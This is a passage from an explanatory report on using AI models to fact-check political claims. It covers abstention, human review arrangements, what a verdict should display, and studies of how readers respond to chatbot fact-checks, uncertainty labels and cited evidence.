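Abstaining may not prevent any errors. Yang's system declined to rule on 6 of 95 claims and made two mistakes on the rest. The same model with an ordinary web search ruled on all 95 and also made two mistakes, so abstaining left six claims unanswered without reducing the total number of mistakes. Five of the six abstentions came when the system had mainly web pages, news or forum posts as evidence. Political claims often have to be checked with sources like these, so a cautious system might decline to rule on many of them.

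### Bringing in a human reviewer

The 40 claims that the selective verifier leaves unanswered may still need verdicts. If a fact-checker reviews them and gets 90% right, that adds 36 correct verdicts to the verifier's 51, for 87 out of 100. The fact-checker does 40% of the work of checking all 100 claims. The 90% may be optimistic, though, because claims that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

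The more common arrangement is to show a person the model's verdict and let them decide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. Collecting separate judgments was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who saw advice they disagreed with mostly kept their own opinion. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the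 time.

Separate judgments were less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard. On average, separate judgments were 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those averages held elsewhere, the AI would have to be right more than about 53% of the time for separate judgments to be more accurate than advice overall. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77% of the time, but many of the models tested on PolitiFact's six ratings would fall short of 53%.

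This arrangement also takes much more labour for fact-checking, where one check can take hours, than for judging a headline. The first person has to judge every claim, and between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person, so the arrangement improves accuracy but saves no labour. A newsroom could use it for the few claims that matter most and use the model's verdict alone to choose which claims to look at first.

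### What should a verdict show?

A reader or reviewer can catch an error only if the verdict includes enough to check it. Take the invented premier who said on March 10, 2025, that unemployment was at a ten-year low. A useful verdict would show the following:

| What to show | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's exact words, with their date and source | "Unemployment is at a ten-year low", March 10, 2025, official transcript | Wrong speaker, altered quotation or old statement |
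| The evidence itself | 3.8% in January 2025; the lowest rate from 2015 to 2024 was 4.0% | Citation that doesn't support the verdict |
| The date of the evidence and the period it covers | Published March 3, 2025, for January | Outdated figure, or one nobody had yet |
| What the search didn't find | No figure for February published by March 10 | Missing evidence treated as a denial |

The last row should also show where the system searched, so readers can judge how much an empty result means. Even then, a half-truth could go undetected, because a reader can check every item shown and still not know what the speaker left out.

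### Do readers use these signals?

In an early experiment, fact-checks by a chatbot did little to help readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, could choose whether to see them, or saw fact-checks by people. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

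ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. Seeing ChatGPT's checks did not significantly change people's discernment, which is the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points.

Some of the effects behind this average were harmful. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because its answers often began by saying the story was possible. The first figure rests on only four headlines and the second on only two. Still, they suggest a risk in selective answering, since readers may take "unsure" as a hint that a claim is true.

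Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those, so the experiment doesn't show that people distrust AI. A more accurate model might have done as well as the human checkers. Participants who chose to open ChatGPT's checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly labelled false, but DeVerna and colleagues caution that this may reflect who chose to look and at which headlines.

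In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed political headlines with chatbots built on a much better model, GPT-5.1, with web search. One chatbot used left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning views, and the other used right-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect right-leaning views. Participants used both chatbots in the paper's first study and picked one in the second. They rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the table shows the average change.

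| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines swayed people about as much as right ones. People resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines somewhat better. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, so they did more good than harm overall. But readers couldn't be relied on to notice the mistakes, even though every answer was supposed to cite at least three sources.

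The label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while ChatGPT's unsure answers had the opposite effect in 2024. The two experiments measured different things, and a one-word label at the start of an answer may sound more doubtful than a paragraph about what is possible. Designers of verifiers that abstain should therefore test the wording on readers.

The chatbot's politics mattered little. People trusted false headlines less after a correct verdict, whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their views. In the first study, however, a politically distant chatbot was less effective when it confirmed a true headline that was unwelcome to the reader. Given a choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the chatbot on their own side. This preference may be less worrying if both chatbots are accurate, and He and colleagues required both to consult fact-checking sites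 where possible. A partisan chatbot without that requirement could be wrong more often and still be persuasive.

Readers look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents that opened on the same page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged. In earlier studies that provided only links, people clicked 10% to 28% of the time. The participants were paid and had up to five minutes per claim, so ordinary readers would probably open fewer documents.

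All participants could open the evidence documents, but they still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors the documents prevented. Adding a written explanation made no difference to how often participants accepted verdicts. The researchers had deliberately hidden where the documents came from. Many participants wanted to know this, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

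The certainty percentage also influenced people, who accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. In this experiment, the researchers had made certainty unrelated to correctness, so paying attention to it didn't help. In real use, it would help only if the model tended to be more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones.

People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. The interviewees preferred excerpts from sources to bare links, because an excerpt shows which part of a source an answer relies on.

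The same team tested labels, percentages and source icons on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, maths and medicine. These signals slightly changed how accurate people thought an answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Readers of political fact-checks seldom get that feedback, so their first impression may last.

More detailed signals of uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. Marking it for each relation stated in the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less.

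Relying on a chatbot may also weaken the skills human reviewers need. In a study by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people judged news headlines and images over four weeks, and were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But MIT News reports that participants who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation without its help. The study is small, but it is another reason to have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the model's.
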